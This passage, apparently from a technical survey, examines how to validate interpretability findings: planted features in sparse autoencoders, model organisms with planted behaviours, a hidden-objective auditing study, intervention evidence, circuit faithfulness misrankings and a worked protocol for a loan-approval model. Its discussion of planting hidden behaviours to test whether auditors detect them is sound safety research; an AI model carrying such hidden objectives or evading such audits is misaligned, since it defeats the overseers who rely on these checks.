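Later tests plant features closer to where discovery methods search. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in real text, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the TopK version recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. A search for a rare phrase in loan applications could therefore fail even with an SAE that reconstructs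 the activations well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a control, an artificial SAE that contains the true features. A sound benchmark should rank this SAE above all the others.

Planting behaviours in whole language models, as in the auditing games, is more realistic, but the results depend on how researchers plant them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 small models trained with seven techniques. Four white-box methods identified the planted behaviour much more easily in some models than in others, depending on the training technique, the behaviour and the base model, even when the models showed the behaviour equally strongly. Mixing examples of the behaviour into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, often made the behaviour harder to identify than adding them afterwards. *How to train your model organism*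 (2026) proposes further checks, such as whether the model keeps its general abilities. According to that paper, the hidden-objective study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported only how reliably the planted behaviour appeared.

Planted features differ from natural ones in other ways too, so success on them may not carry over. Researchers can plant only what they can name, so a planted feature is never unknown in the way "the keys" was. They also tend to plant strong effects. A model that praises every researcher from one company is much easier to detect than one that approves 3.7 percentage points more applicants of a minority religion. A fairer test would plant an effect of about that size and spread it through ordinary training data. A method's failure to find a planted feature is more informative than its success, because a method that fails on a strong, nameable feature is unlikely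 to do better on a weak, unfamiliar one.

An agent's findings can be checked against published discoveries instead of planted ones, but Haklay and colleagues found problems with that too. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, explained the components of circuits from six earlier analyses. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses. A simpler version, which read a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own, did about equally well. Agreement with published work therefore can't show that the agent discovered anything.

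### Intervention

The checks so far test the method more than the individual finding. To test a finding, the analyst changes the feature and sees whether the output moves as predicted. Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusals to set out how much each kind of evidence supports:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | An observer can read refusal from that layer | The model computes refusal there |
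| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The claim about that prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

By this standard, an automated label is evidence of the first kind, since it predicts when a latent is active. An edited loan application is evidence of the second kind, and it covers the applications and wording the analyst tried.

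An intervention can also be too coarse to isolate one feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that no method can separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. Edits that always make a letter both more formal and longer have the same problem, so the analyst needs a second set of edits that changes only the length.

The prediction should be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi could reject their explanation of the keys because it predicted that removing a latent would restore the right answers, and accuracy dropped instead. If they had predicted only that the latent "affects" performance, the same drop would have confirmed the prediction.

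Interventions inside a model raise another difficulty, because the score that summarises them can favour the wrong explanation. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They replaced the signals on every connection outside each circuit and calculated two numbers. The first was a version of faithfulness, which measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's:

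$$F = -\operatorname{mean}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{circuit}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The second number, $Q$, measured the circuit's performance on new prompts, in most tasks by how often it gave the same answer as the full model. A misranking was a pair of circuits in which the one with the higher $F$ had the lower $Q$.

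On four tasks, including the Mary and John sentences, the worse circuit ranked higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four discovery methods had produced the circuits. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a discovery method, by swapping components in and out of published ones, and faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of these pairs on the same tasks. Those figures are for replacement signals taken from other prompts. When zeros were used instead, the rate on a task about completing years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the higher-ranked circuits were worse by 26 percentage points on average.

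Geng and colleagues argue that the misrankings occur because the replaced signals change the conditions in which the circuit operates, so a circuit can score well by suiting the altered conditions. When they tested this by restoring some of the full model's original signals, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed.

But some of the misrankings may not be errors. Suppose the full model approves an application with probability 0.55, one circuit gives 0.49 and another gives 0.95. The first circuit is much closer to the model ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0.007, compared with 0.69), but only the second gives the same answer as the model. The first therefore ranks higher on faithfulness and the second ranks higher on $Q$. For an analyst who defines relevance by probabilities, the faithfulness ranking is the better one here. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree near a decision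 boundary. The losses on these four tasks were also small when the replacement signals came from other single prompts, averaging one to four points between edited circuits. Disagreement near the boundary is a harder way to explain the average losses with other replacement signals, which reached 16 points on one task when the signals were averaged over many prompts and 26 when they were zeros.

Misrankings also occurred with scores that use the logit difference, so they may affect the transfer tests by Rai and colleagues. An analyst comparing two circuits should at least check that the same circuit scores better with more than one kind of replacement, and on answers as well as probabilities.

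### A protocol for the loan model

Suppose a bank combines these checks on 2,500 applications. It first runs its model on every application and randomly divides the applications into 500 for discovery, 1,000 for testing and 1,000 for intervention.

The bank uses a language model and an SAE to propose 40 candidate features from the 500 discovery applications and their decisions. For each candidate, it writes down a definition, the expected direction of the effect and instructions for editing a text. It doesn't change these later, so nobody can adjust a label to fit the results.

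Another model marks which of the 40 features each of the 1,000 test applications contains, without seeing the decisions. The bank then compares approval rates with and without each feature. Because it is testing 40 features, it lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/40 = 0.00125. As a random control, the bank shuffles the decisions among the applications and repeats all 40 comparisons. If several features still pass the threshold, something is wrong with the procedure.

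For each feature that passes, the bank creates two versions of each of the last 1,000 applications, one with the feature and one without it, and counts how often the two versions get different decisions. It also rewords the same applications without changing any candidate feature, to measure how often editing alone changes the decision.

| Candidate | Approved with / without it | $p$-value | After editing: approved only with / only without it |
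|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 60% / 42% | below 0.00001 | 62 / 58 |
| Formal tone | 58% / 46% | 0.0002 | 95 / 50 |
| Mentions a pet | 62% / 50% | 0.02 | not tested |
| Neutral rewording | | | 52 / 49 |

The pet feature fails because it is one of 40 hypotheses, though it would have passed if tested alone. Owning a home has the strongest association with approval, but adding it to an application changes about as many decisions to approval as to rejection, much like the neutral rewording. Homeowners probably get more approvals because they earn more. Formal tone raises approval by 4.5 points, and McNemar's test gives $z = 45/\sqrt{145} \approx 3.7$, so it is the only one of the three that the bank should report. The bank should first check that the formal versions aren't also longer or more detailed.

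Editing the texts for only the two candidates that pass takes 4,000 decisions, while editing them for all 40 would take 80,000. However, the comparison of approval rates drops features that matter only in balanced combinations, and it can't assess a feature that appears in none of the applications. If the bank can run the extra decisions, it should edit the texts for the other 38 candidates too.

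**The bank then repeats the whole search with new random seeds for the proposing model and the SAE, and a new division of the applications.** It must not carry over any candidates from the first run, because the new test applications include some that suggested them. The instability of SAEs suggests that a feature confirmed by only one run may still be real, but the overlap between runs helps estimate how many features the search misses. Suppose the first run confirms six features, the second confirms five, and three are the same. The method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping gives a total of 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 features. The two runs found eight different features, so about two would remain. This assumes that the runs are independent and that every feature is equally easy to find. Two runs of the same methods are likely to miss the same features, so the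 real number is probably higher.
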